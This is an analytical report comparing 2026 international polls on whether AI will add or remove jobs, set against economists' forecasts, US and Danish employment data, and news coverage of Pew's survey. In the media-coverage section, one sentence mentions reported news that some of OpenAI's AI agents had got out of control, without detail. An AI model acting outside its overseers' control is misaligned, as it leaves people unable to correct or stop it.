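| Pew | 2018 | 10 countries | Usually telephone or face to face | Will robots and computers do much of the work people do now? | At least 65% "definitely" or "probably" in every country |

### The two sets of 37 countries

Both surveys have 37 countries by coincidence. Gallup is covering more than 140 countries in 2026, and its 37 are the first for which it has published results. News reports name 16 of them. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) lists India, Australia and Malaysia as absent. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote the report, had not seen results for Germany or France.

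| Coverage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both surveys | Britain, Canada, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore, the United States |
| Both, perhaps with different boundaries | The Palestinian territories |
| Gallup only | China, Egypt, Ireland, Malawi, Malta, New Zealand, Vietnam |
| Pew only | Australia, France, Germany, India, Malaysia |

The overlap is therefore at least eight countries, or nine with the Palestinian territories, where Pew's sample leaves out Gaza. It is at most 30, because seven of Gallup's countries are not on Pew's list, though the maximum is probably 28. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) lists Britain, Canada, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States as the only wealthy Western countries in Gallup's sample, which would also exclude Greece, Italy, Spain and Sweden.

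The surveys' country lists differ enough to affect the medians. Gallup's includes China, where 90% of people who know about AI feel something positive about it, but not Australia, which is tied as the most pessimistic country about jobs. However, results from the eight shared countries show that these differences are not the main reason for the opposite headlines.

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. In Pew's survey, Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs than to remove them. In Britain, Canada, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore, people feel more positive than negative about AI but more often expect it to remove jobs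 than to add them.

Gallup's and Pew's findings for Britain, for example, are compatible. Gallup found that 63% of Britons who knew about AI were worried about it, but an even larger share felt at least one positive emotion about it. Pew found that 61% of Britons expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

### Feelings about AI

Gault lists five subjects in Gallup's survey: awareness of AI, frequency of use, emotional response, expected impact and trust. None of them is employment.

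To measure emotional responses to AI, Gallup asked separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. The 72% said yes to at least one positive emotion, and the 41% to at least one negative emotion. In a country with exactly those percentages, at least 13% of people would be in both groups. Curiosity was the most common positive emotion. A bookkeeper who is curious about AI but expects it to eliminate bookkeeping jobs would therefore count towards both Gallup's optimistic headline and Pew's pessimistic one.

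Gallup chose this format after testing a simpler one. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. The interviewers asked participants whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African thought AI could easily take over their work but might still make the world better.

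Pew's question about AI in daily life resembles the version that Gallup rejected, although Pew softens the choice by offering "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, 89% of Americans chose one of the two answers that included concern. Gallup found that 74% of Americans who knew about AI were worried. "Worried" is a stronger word than "concerned", and Gallup's respondents could answer no.

The two pollsters also put their questions to different groups. Gallup skipped its questions about attitudes for anyone who had not heard of AI tools, and the median share who had heard of them was 81%. If 72% of that group feel something positive, that is only 58% of all adults. In Malawi, where 12% of adults know about AI, only about 120 of the roughly 1,000 people sampled would have answered, for a margin of error of about 11 points at a design effect of 1.5. Pew asked everyone its jobs question,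 including people who had heard nothing about AI, and offered "not sure" as an answer. Gallup's figures leave out many of the people who would probably have chosen it.

Many of the people who answered Gallup's attitude questions had never tried AI. *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that a median of 57% of all adults, including those who had not heard of AI, had never used it. In a country at the median for both awareness (81%) and use (43%), just under half of the people who had heard of AI would never have used it. Gault mistakenly reports the 43% who have ever used AI as the share who use it daily. Even in Singapore, where daily use was highest, only 46% used AI every day.

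Finally, Gallup told people what it meant by AI. In test interviews, most participants thought of chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup therefore described common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country. Pew's jobs question doesn't define AI, so more of its respondents may have had robots in mind, which could make their answers gloomier.

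### Expected effects on people's lives and countries

Gallup's questions about emotions are less similar to Pew's than its questions about AI's expected impact, which drew less positive answers. Among people who knew about AI, a majority in 25 of the 37 countries thought it would improve their daily lives, but a majority in only 18 thought it would benefit their country.

| What people judged | Pollster | Countries where optimists outnumber pessimists | Countries where optimists are a majority |
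|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI | Gallup | 34 | – |
| Effect on daily life | Gallup | – | 25 |
| Effect on the country | Gallup | – | 18 |
| Number of jobs in the country | Pew | 1 | 0 |

The fall from 25 to 18 reflects a change of subject, from people's own lives to their country, because the pollster, respondents and standard are the same. The further fall to zero reflects several changes, the largest probably being that Pew asked only about jobs. People can expect AI to benefit a country through better medicine or cheaper services and still expect it to reduce employment. In the United States, 36% of those who know about AI think it will mostly help the country, while 5% of all adults in Pew's survey expect it to add jobs. In Singapore, the share expecting a national benefit is 77%, but there too, more people expect AI to reduce jobs than to add them.

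The headlines differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. Gallup's answer format made its result more positive, and leaving out people who had not heard of AI probably did too.

### The number of jobs in the country

The closest match to Pew's jobs question is in Gallup's American poll, where 79% of adults said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years. Pew's figure for Americans was 71%, or 83% among those who gave a definite answer, so Gallup's falls between the two. The shorter period could have raised Gallup's figure, because people who expect heavy losses and then a recovery are more likely to predict fewer jobs over 10 years than over Pew's 20.

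In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans expecting job losses was 75% in earlier years, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. Pew asked only in 2024 and 2026, but if opinion moved the same way in both series, most of Pew's increase came between 2025 and 2026. Gallup found that worry had grown most among people early and late in their careers. Pew likewise recorded its largest increase among adults under 30.

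YouGov asked people to compare the number of jobs AI would destroy with the number it would create, which is less ambiguous than "fewer jobs". The most common answer in all nine countries was still that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Only 6% to 14% expected it to create more, and 11% to 23% thought the two would roughly balance. These results look much like Pew's for rich countries.

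The polls agree less on individual countries. In YouGov's poll, 66% of both Britons and Australians expected a net loss of jobs. In Pew's, 61% of Britons and 76% of Australians expected fewer jobs. The difference between a 15-point gap in one poll and none in the other is too large to be chance, since its margin of error would be about 7 points with 1,000 people in each sample and a design effect of 1.5. Opinion may have changed between August 2025 and spring 2026. Interview mode may also have affected the results, because YouGov questioned everyone online, while Pew has usually telephoned Britons and used an online panel in Australia. That could account for a few points but probably not all 15.

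In YouGov's survey, as in Pew's, some of the difference between more and less pessimistic countries seems to come from people without a view. In the least pessimistic country, 45% expected a net loss, and YouGov's published ranges imply that at most 14% expected a net gain and at most 23% a balance. At least 18% therefore gave none of these answers, compared with at most 17% in Britain and Australia.

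YouGov also asked about AI's effects so far, and here countries differed sharply. On job security, Britain had a net score of −56, meaning negative answers exceeded positive ones by 56 points, while Italy scored +6 and Spain +10. Yet Italians and Spaniards also expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, so they apparently think the losses are still to come.

### One's own job

Most people who expect job losses in their country are not worried about their own job. In YouGov's nine countries, 16% to 27% of workers were worried about AI's effect on their current job, including 3% to 9% who were very worried. The lowest share expecting a net loss of jobs nationally was 45%. A British participant in Gallup's test interviews similarly had little personal worry but was more concerned about jobs in general, especially for people starting their careers.

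The gap narrows when the question is about future careers. The share worried about their future career was 33% to 36% in the four English-speaking countries and 21% to 28% in the five Western European ones. Among adults under 30, it was 40% to 49% in the English-speaking countries. In the United States, young people who were worried outnumbered those who were not by 10 percentage points. Older workers can expect to retire before AI affects their job, which is one reason people worry less about their current jobs than about their careers.

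YouGov's national question asked respondents for a forecast about the country, while its personal questions asked how they felt about their own situation. The switch from forecast to feeling could have a large effect on the answers. When S&P Global asked American internet users whether AI might replace their job, about half agreed, but people can agree that something might happen without much conviction and without worrying about it.

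Gallup International also asked about personal worry, and its results reverse Pew's pattern between rich and poor countries. The net score (the percentage worried minus the percentage not worried) was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. People with more education were less worried (−14) than people with less (+1), but in many of Pew's middle-income countries, better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses.

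Asking people about their own jobs rather than national employment lowers alarm in Britain or Canada, but apparently raises it in the Philippines. The Philippines had a net score of +61 in Gallup International's survey, so at least 61% of respondents must have been worried about their own job. In Pew's survey, fewer than half of Filipinos can have said "fewer jobs", because "not sure" was the more common answer. Both patterns can be true. A nurse in Denmark may expect AI to eliminate many office jobs but feel safe herself, while a call-centre worker in Manila may have no idea what will happen to national employment but worry a lot about the call centre.

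The sampling makes this less certain. Gallup International used quota samples, which recruit set numbers of people by age, sex and other traits, in 33 countries and random samples in only 26. In four countries it surveyed only urban residents. Online samples in poorer countries tend to include too many educated people, which would lower measured worry there, but also too many young people, which would raise it.

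Its percentages also include people without jobs. Worldwide, 36% of respondents were worried, 46% were not and 14% were outside the workforce. Among those who gave a view, 44% were worried (36 out of 82). In Pakistan, only 13% of respondents were worried and 10% were not, while 52% did no paid work and nearly 26% gave no answer. Among Pakistanis who gave a view, 57% were worried (13 out of 23), a higher share than worldwide.

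Someone who agrees with Ipsos's statement that AI will create many new jobs can still tell Pew "fewer jobs", because they may expect AI to destroy even more. Ipsos also runs a yearly AI Monitor, which has asked whether AI will make the job market better or worse within three to five years, and how likely it is to replace the respondent's own job. The job-market question covers pay and conditions as well as the number of jobs, and it covers a much shorter period than Pew's. In many middle-income countries, Ipsos's online respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, so fewer of them are likely to be unsure.

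### Pew's 2018 survey of automation

Pew's 2018 survey found larger majorities than its 2026 one. In all ten countries, at least 65% of adults answered "definitely" or "probably", with the lowest share in the United States. The two surveys' questions are too different to conclude that people have become less worried about machines and work since 2018.

In 2018, Pew asked whether robots and computers would do much of the work then done by people within 50 years. The Taipei Times describes the results as expectations of significant job losses, but machines can take over work without reducing the number of jobs. Farm machinery took over most harvesting work, and employment in other industries grew. Pew asked separately about the difficulty of finding work.

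The earlier answer options also made large majorities more likely. People who leaned only slightly towards expecting something could say "probably", and Pew counted them together with those who were certain. In 2026, such people could choose "not sure".

In 2018, at least 65% of Hungarians expected machines to take over much human work. In 2026, 50% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Most or all of this apparent fall of at least 15 points could come from offering "not sure" as an answer, because 68% of Hungarians who gave a definite answer in 2026 expected fewer jobs. In the United States, a direct comparison would show a rise from 65% to 71%.

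The 2018 survey shows that pessimism about work predates generative AI and doesn't always come with pessimism about the economy. Majorities in Japan (74%), Poland (61%) and Hungary (52%) thought automation would make the economy more efficient, compared with 33% in Italy. Bruce Stokes, then Pew's director of global economic attitudes, said people's worries about jobs and inequality were much stronger than their belief that automation would bring greater efficiency or new kinds of work.

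### Findings that hold across the polls

Whenever pollsters ask how AI will affect the number of jobs in a country, far more people expect losses than gains almost everywhere. This holds for periods of 10 and 20 years, whether or not the question explicitly compares jobs lost with jobs created. The size of the majority expecting losses depends on the wording and on how many people are unsure, but the small share expecting gains varies little. The median share expecting more jobs was 9% in Pew's survey, and none of YouGov's nine countries exceeded 14%.

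Younger people are also more worried about work under most question wordings. They are more likely than older people to expect fewer jobs in many of the countries Pew surveyed, more likely to fear for their careers in YouGov's survey, and slightly more worried about their own jobs in Gallup International's survey. However, older people are more likely to be concerned about the use of AI in daily life.

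Wealthy English-speaking countries are among the most negative on questions about AI and society. The United States had the largest share of worried people in Gallup's survey, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), Britain (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). All except the Netherlands have English as an official or main language. In a poll covered by GZERO Media, Americans and Canadians had the highest net share who thought AI would make society worse. But in YouGov's ranking of countries by worry about current jobs, the English-speaking ones were spread fairly evenly.

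Daily AI use averaged 29% in Gallup's seven wealthy Western countries and 17% in the other 30, so lack of experience with AI doesn't explain the worry in those seven. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI. Gallup can't tell whether daily users are less worried because using AI reassures them or because calmer people use it more.

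Nigerians are consistently hopeful about AI. Nigeria is the only country where Pew found "more jobs" ahead, and one of only four where Gallup found that more than half of people strongly trust AI's answers to be accurate. It was also the most positive country in GZERO Media's poll about society. Brazil was among the most positive countries in GZERO's poll too, but in Pew's survey Brazilians were as likely as Americans to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

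## What experts expect and what employment figures show

Pew's survey measures expectations, so it is not evidence of how many jobs there will be in 2046. The 76% of South Koreans who expect fewer jobs may be right, but most of them have no special knowledge of the subject. Informed forecasts and employment figures since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are better guides.

### AI experts

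In 2024, Pew asked both AI experts and the American public its question about jobs. The experts were much less pessimistic, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

| Answer | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More jobs | 19% | 5% |
| Not much difference | about 33% | 14% |
| Not sure or no answer | about 9% | 17% |

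Twice as many experts expected job losses as expected gains, so they were hardly optimistic. When people who were unsure are excluded, 43% of experts and 77% of the public expected fewer jobs, which widens the gap from 25 points to 34.

Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and looking up their email addresses. The 1,013 who took part all lived in the United States and answered between August and October 2024. Pew could not weight the answers because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

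The experts also specialize in AI, not employment. Someone who builds translation software may know what it will be able to do in five years but not how many translators agencies will keep. Many have a personal stake, since 76% expected AI to benefit them, compared with 24% of the public. Their answers are two years old. The American public has become more pessimistic since then, and the experts may have too.

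Pew Research Center also asked both groups about individual occupations. The experts take a milder view of total employment, but not because they think particular jobs are safe.

| Occupation | Experts who expect fewer jobs | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |

At least 34% of the experts (73 minus 39) must have expected fewer cashiers without expecting fewer jobs overall. For the public, the same subtraction gives a minimum of 9%. Experts seem more likely than the public to believe that an occupation can shrink while people find other work.

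### Economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts from 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked about the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in 2025. The median economist expected it to fall by 1.6 points in five years, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, and to reach about 58% by 2050. Population ageing accounts for part of the expected fall.

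The economists also considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table combines the probabilities that economists gave these scenarios with the participation forecasts in HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

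| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Participation rate in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

The faster AI advances, the fewer people the economists expect to be working or looking for work. They expect the participation rate to be 2.2 percentage points lower under moderate progress than under slow progress, a difference of about 6 million people at today's population. If "fewer jobs" means fewer than there would be without AI, a typical economist in this group would probably have to choose that answer. The participation rate isn't an exact measure of jobs, because it includes people who are looking for work, and because some people might stop working if AI made them rich enough to retire.

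In the rapid scenario, the economists attributed to AI about half of the 7.6-point fall from 62.6% to 55.0%. Each point represents 2.76 million people, so AI's share comes to roughly 10 million jobs. They were very uncertain about the 55.0% figure, with a typical 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. They expected unemployment of only about 6% in this scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

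Economists disagree more openly about the near future. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, sponsored a survey of 120 American economists and labour-market experts. For the next 12 months, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. Only 70 to 100 of them answered many of the AI questions, so the 52% is weak evidence of a majority. They also disagreed about software development, which ranked near the top of both the list of occupations likely to lose the most jobs to AI and the list of those likely to gain the most.

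Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, produced one of the larger estimates of disruption in October 2026. He calculated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The calculation assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague had estimated the displaced share at 6% to 7%.

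The 9% includes everyone who loses their current work, even those who later find another job, so it is not a forecast that total employment will be 9% lower. Briggs earlier described these workers as people who would move to new positions. He also found that firms have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions, so a stable labour market in a growing economy would be poor evidence that workers are no longer at risk.

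In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger (2026) expects new work to replace most of the old. Berger is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, but expects painful changes in which jobs people do, with lower pay for some of those who have to change jobs.

The usual argument for this view is that automation makes products cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and the firms that supply those things hire more workers. AI may also create tasks that do not exist yet. The argument is weakest in assuming that people will remain better than machines at enough of these new tasks. Karger and colleagues note that standard economic models predict no long-run effect of technology on employment but make no clear prediction for the short run. In July 2026, hundreds of economists signed an open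 letter warning that AI could put many people out of work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of an effect so far is among Americans in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment growth in each group by age.

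Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

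Employment among young people has fallen mostly because firms have hired fewer of them, not because they have dismissed more. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, judging by data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, it would have removed at most about 1.2% of all jobs in these firms. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022 (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2%).

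The main objection is that exposed occupations differ in other ways, especially in employing more graduates, who may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample the adjusted gap is 6 points, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the adjustment could remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. They also find that young workers' employment has diverged in a similar way in occupations with few graduates.

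The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 they were back at about their 2018–19 position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it. The end of the pandemic boom alone should not have pushed them below their old position.

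Higher interest rates, which also began in 2022, do not seem to explain the gap. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves it at 18 points. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates were a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring.

The payroll sample may not represent the country. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average firm and have more staff in exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with zero inside the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. For professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for young office workers in those industries and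 much weaker for young workers in general.

### Evidence from Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Danish occupations exposed to AI. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, employment changes at Danish firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI had caused the decline, employment should have fallen most at the firms that use AI most.

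The Danish result could miss a real effect of AI on junior hiring. A firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that already uses it, and researchers find it hard to measure how much a firm uses AI. These possibilities also make it harder to test the claim that AI reduces junior hiring. The Danish result is still a good reason not to treat the American 19% as the effect of AI alone.

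The same update describes another rival explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could account for the falling share of junior staff among new hires. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who would have no colleagues working beside them. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. The two teams may disagree because they used different data.

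None of these studies covers a middle-income country. Workers in such countries are less exposed to AI on average, but India and the Philippines do a lot of office work for foreign companies. If an American bank replaced a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the lost jobs would not appear in American payroll data. Studies of American and Danish workers are therefore little help in judging whether Filipinos or Indians are right to be unsure.

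### Total employment and layoffs

Researchers cannot trace any large job loss across the American economy to AI. In the ADP sample, employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. In an analysis dated 14 October, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre that uses a national household survey, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

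A review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that firms that adopted AI increased their staff by 10% over the next two years, and that job advertisements for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations. But growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and some of their growth may have come from taking business away from firms that didn't.

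American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, the latest month reported, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A loss of 6,000 is far too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this kind. According to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, which comes to about 800,000 in total.

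US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, partly because people left the labour market. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million in a year. One economist Rainey quotes thinks the economy has run out of people to hire. That is hard to reconcile with pay rising by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%, since employers who are short of workers usually have to offer more. The low unemployment rate rules out mass lay-offs followed by long job searches, but some people may have given up looking, and the rate does not count them.

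The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 617,189 job cuts announced by American employers from January to October 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts the firm counted in 2025. That share may be higher in 2026, because companies increasingly cite AI. But even if AI caused all 617,189 cuts, they would amount to about 0.4% of American jobs.

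Employers may blame AI for too many of their lay-offs, but they don't announce the vacancies they leave unfilled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects firms to keep hiring and laying off few workers for another year. In such a market, lay-off counts would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

These figures cover less than four years, while Pew asked about the next 20 years. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that any lasting effect of today's language models would probably take years to appear in employment data, as the effects of earlier technologies did. Employment has not fallen generally so far, which is evidence against sudden mass job loss but only weak evidence about 2046.

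### When some occupations shrink and employment grows

AI can cut jobs in one part of the economy while the total rises. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million, so total employment has risen by 3.7 million. They also cite researchers who estimate that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic growth trend had continued. Those researchers say that AI may explain only part of this gap, because interest rates rose and many firms overhired during the pandemic.

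Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, its effect on total employment would depend on what happened elsewhere in the economy. Some people who would have become office workers took other jobs, and spending on data centres created work for builders and electricians. The first row of the table shows the actual changes, in millions of jobs, and the other three rows are invented.

| | White-collar jobs | All other jobs | Total |
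|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change since April 2023 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +3.7 |
| AI's effect if it creates no other jobs | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| AI's effect if it creates 1 million other jobs | −1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| AI's effect if it creates 2 million other jobs | −1.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Employment grew by 3.7 million in all three invented cases, but AI reduced that growth in the first two and added to it in the third. The actual figures fit all three, because nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

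Pew's question is about total jobs in the country, so the fall in white-collar jobs does not by itself make "fewer jobs" the right answer. The rise of 3.7 million does not make that answer wrong either. The strict reading of the question compares employment with what it would be without AI. On that reading, "fewer jobs" is correct in the first two invented cases and "more jobs" is correct in the third.

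## How the survey was reported

Pew published its report on a Thursday, and by Saturday news sites in at least five countries had written about it. They used the same figures but led with different ones. The European broadcaster Euronews put employment first in *Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs* (2026). CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television, did not mention jobs in its headline, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). The table lists seven of these articles by date.

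| Outlet | Country | Date | Subject of the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| АПН | Russia | 17 September | What people around the world expect from AI |
| Southern, in Search Engine Journal | United States | 17 September | More people expect AI to cut jobs than to add them |
| Horváth, in 444 | Hungary | 17 September | Worry about AI has grown in Hungary, and half expect job losses |
| TechSpot | United States | 18 September | Most of the world expects fewer jobs, Americans especially |
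| CGTN | China | 18 September | China is ahead in trust to regulate AI |
| Euronews | Europe-wide | 19 September | Fear of job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs |
| The News International | Pakistan | 19 September | Whether people trust China more than the United States on AI |

Most of these choices are easy to understand, since editors look for their own country in an international poll and Pakistan is one of the places where people trust China most. The headline in Search Engine Journal, a trade site for online marketers, is the closest to Pew's own title and the hardest to fault, because it compares two answers and adds nothing about change, emotion or the size of the majority.

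A report with a national angle can also be fuller than one with a global angle. Horváth gave Hungarian readers the share for every answer, including the quarter who were unsure, and pointed out that Pew had finished its interviews before news broke that some of OpenAI's AI agents had got out of control. The News International called the survey timely because Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had just spoken in favour of slowing AI development. Von der Leyen spoke in September, after Pew's last interviews in June, so her speech cannot have influenced the answers.

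The articles gave different figures for the size of the survey. Horváth wrote that Pew had questioned more than 42,000 people in 37 countries, which matches the 42,151 people Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed outside the United States. The News International put the number above 50,000, which includes the Americans.

### Trust in China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI

Pew asked people whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union (EU) to regulate AI effectively. Respondents rated each power separately, so they could trust all three or none. A lead for China therefore means that more people trust China than trust either of the others, not that people chose China over them.

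The News International reported that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. It named five places where more people trusted China than either of the other two: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

CGTN's summary of its article limits the result to "12 countries and regions", about a third of the 37 in the survey. The headline refers only to "Pew's latest survey", so a reader could easily take it to cover all 37. It is true of the group that Pew asked, or at least of its middle-income members, but the result gives no information about the other 25 countries.

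Pew probably asked the question only in the 12 places that were not in its 2025 survey of AI. That survey covered 25 countries and already included a question about regulation. The 12 places are Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. All five places where The News International found China ahead are on this list. If those five were chosen at random from the 19 middle-income countries, all of them would be on the list only about one time in 46.

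The News International's medians fit less well, because they come from seven places, while ten of the 12 newcomers are middle-income. The seven could be the Asian ones (the five places above, the Philippines and Thailand), but that is a guess.

If the guess about the 12 is right, Pew did not ask the question in the United States or any EU country in 2026. The result would then show how people in mostly middle-income countries rate three foreign powers. The News International wrote in a subheading that trust in AI regulation varies "sharply by income level", but that claim would have little support, since Chile and Singapore would be the only high-income countries in the comparison.

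The 2025 results were very different. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025), published that October in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that people trusted the EU more than the United States or China, and their own country most of all. Someone who saw that headline and then CGTN's would conclude that China had overtaken the EU in 11 months. The table compares the 2025 figures from Poushter and colleagues with those for 2026.

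| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries behind the medians | 25 | 7, all middle-income |
| EU members among them | 9 | 0 |
| Trust the EU | 53% | 34% |
| Trust the United States | 37% | 35% |
| Trust China | 27% | 43% |

These columns can't show a change in opinion, because they describe different countries. In 2025, the median for trust in the EU was 54% in the nine member countries surveyed and 48% in the others. The EU was far ahead of China even among non-members, so the absence of EU members from the 2026 medians is not the main reason for the contrast. The non-members in 2025 included Canada, Australia and Japan, which are all richer than the seven countries in the 2026 medians.

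Low trust in the EU also does not necessarily mean distrust. In 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI and 34% did not, which leaves about one person in eight who gave neither answer. That group may well be larger in countries where people seldom hear about EU law. Without the share who distrust each power, readers cannot tell whether the 34% trust figure for 2026 reflects hostility to the EU or the lack of an opinion about it.

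The News International, citing Pew's Moira Fagan, suggests that China's improved image in many middle-income countries over the past year contributes to trust in its AI regulation. That is plausible, because people who like a country tend to trust it on specific subjects too. Testing it would require asking the question about regulation at two different times in the same countries.

The choice of countries affects the results just as much in Pew's wider work on China's image. Asia Times argues that a survey with more wealthy democracies, or more of China's neighbours, would have produced a different headline. In Pakistan, 84% trust China and 36% trust the United States. In the Philippines, 81% call the United States a reliable partner and 42% say the same of China. Adding or removing a few such countries could reverse the order of the medians.

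If Pew had asked about regulation in all 37 countries, China would probably not have led. The 25 countries surveyed in 2025 make up two-thirds of the list, and the EU's median in those countries was 26 points above China's. Closing that gap in a year would take a very large shift.

### "Now outweighs"

The word "now" in the English headline from Euronews suggests that hope of new jobs once matched or exceeded fear of losses. Pew has no evidence of such a reversal. It had previously asked the jobs question only in the United States, where pessimists were already 59 points ahead in 2024.

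Pew's data don't show whether the balance has changed in the other 36 countries. A recent reversal is unlikely in at least some of them, because in 2018 large majorities in all ten countries Pew surveyed thought automation would make jobs harder to find.

A more generous reading is that "now" just means "according to a new study", as it often does in headlines. But according to the same article's summary, fear and uncertainty about jobs "remain present worldwide". That wording suggests continuity and includes the uncertainty that the headline omits.

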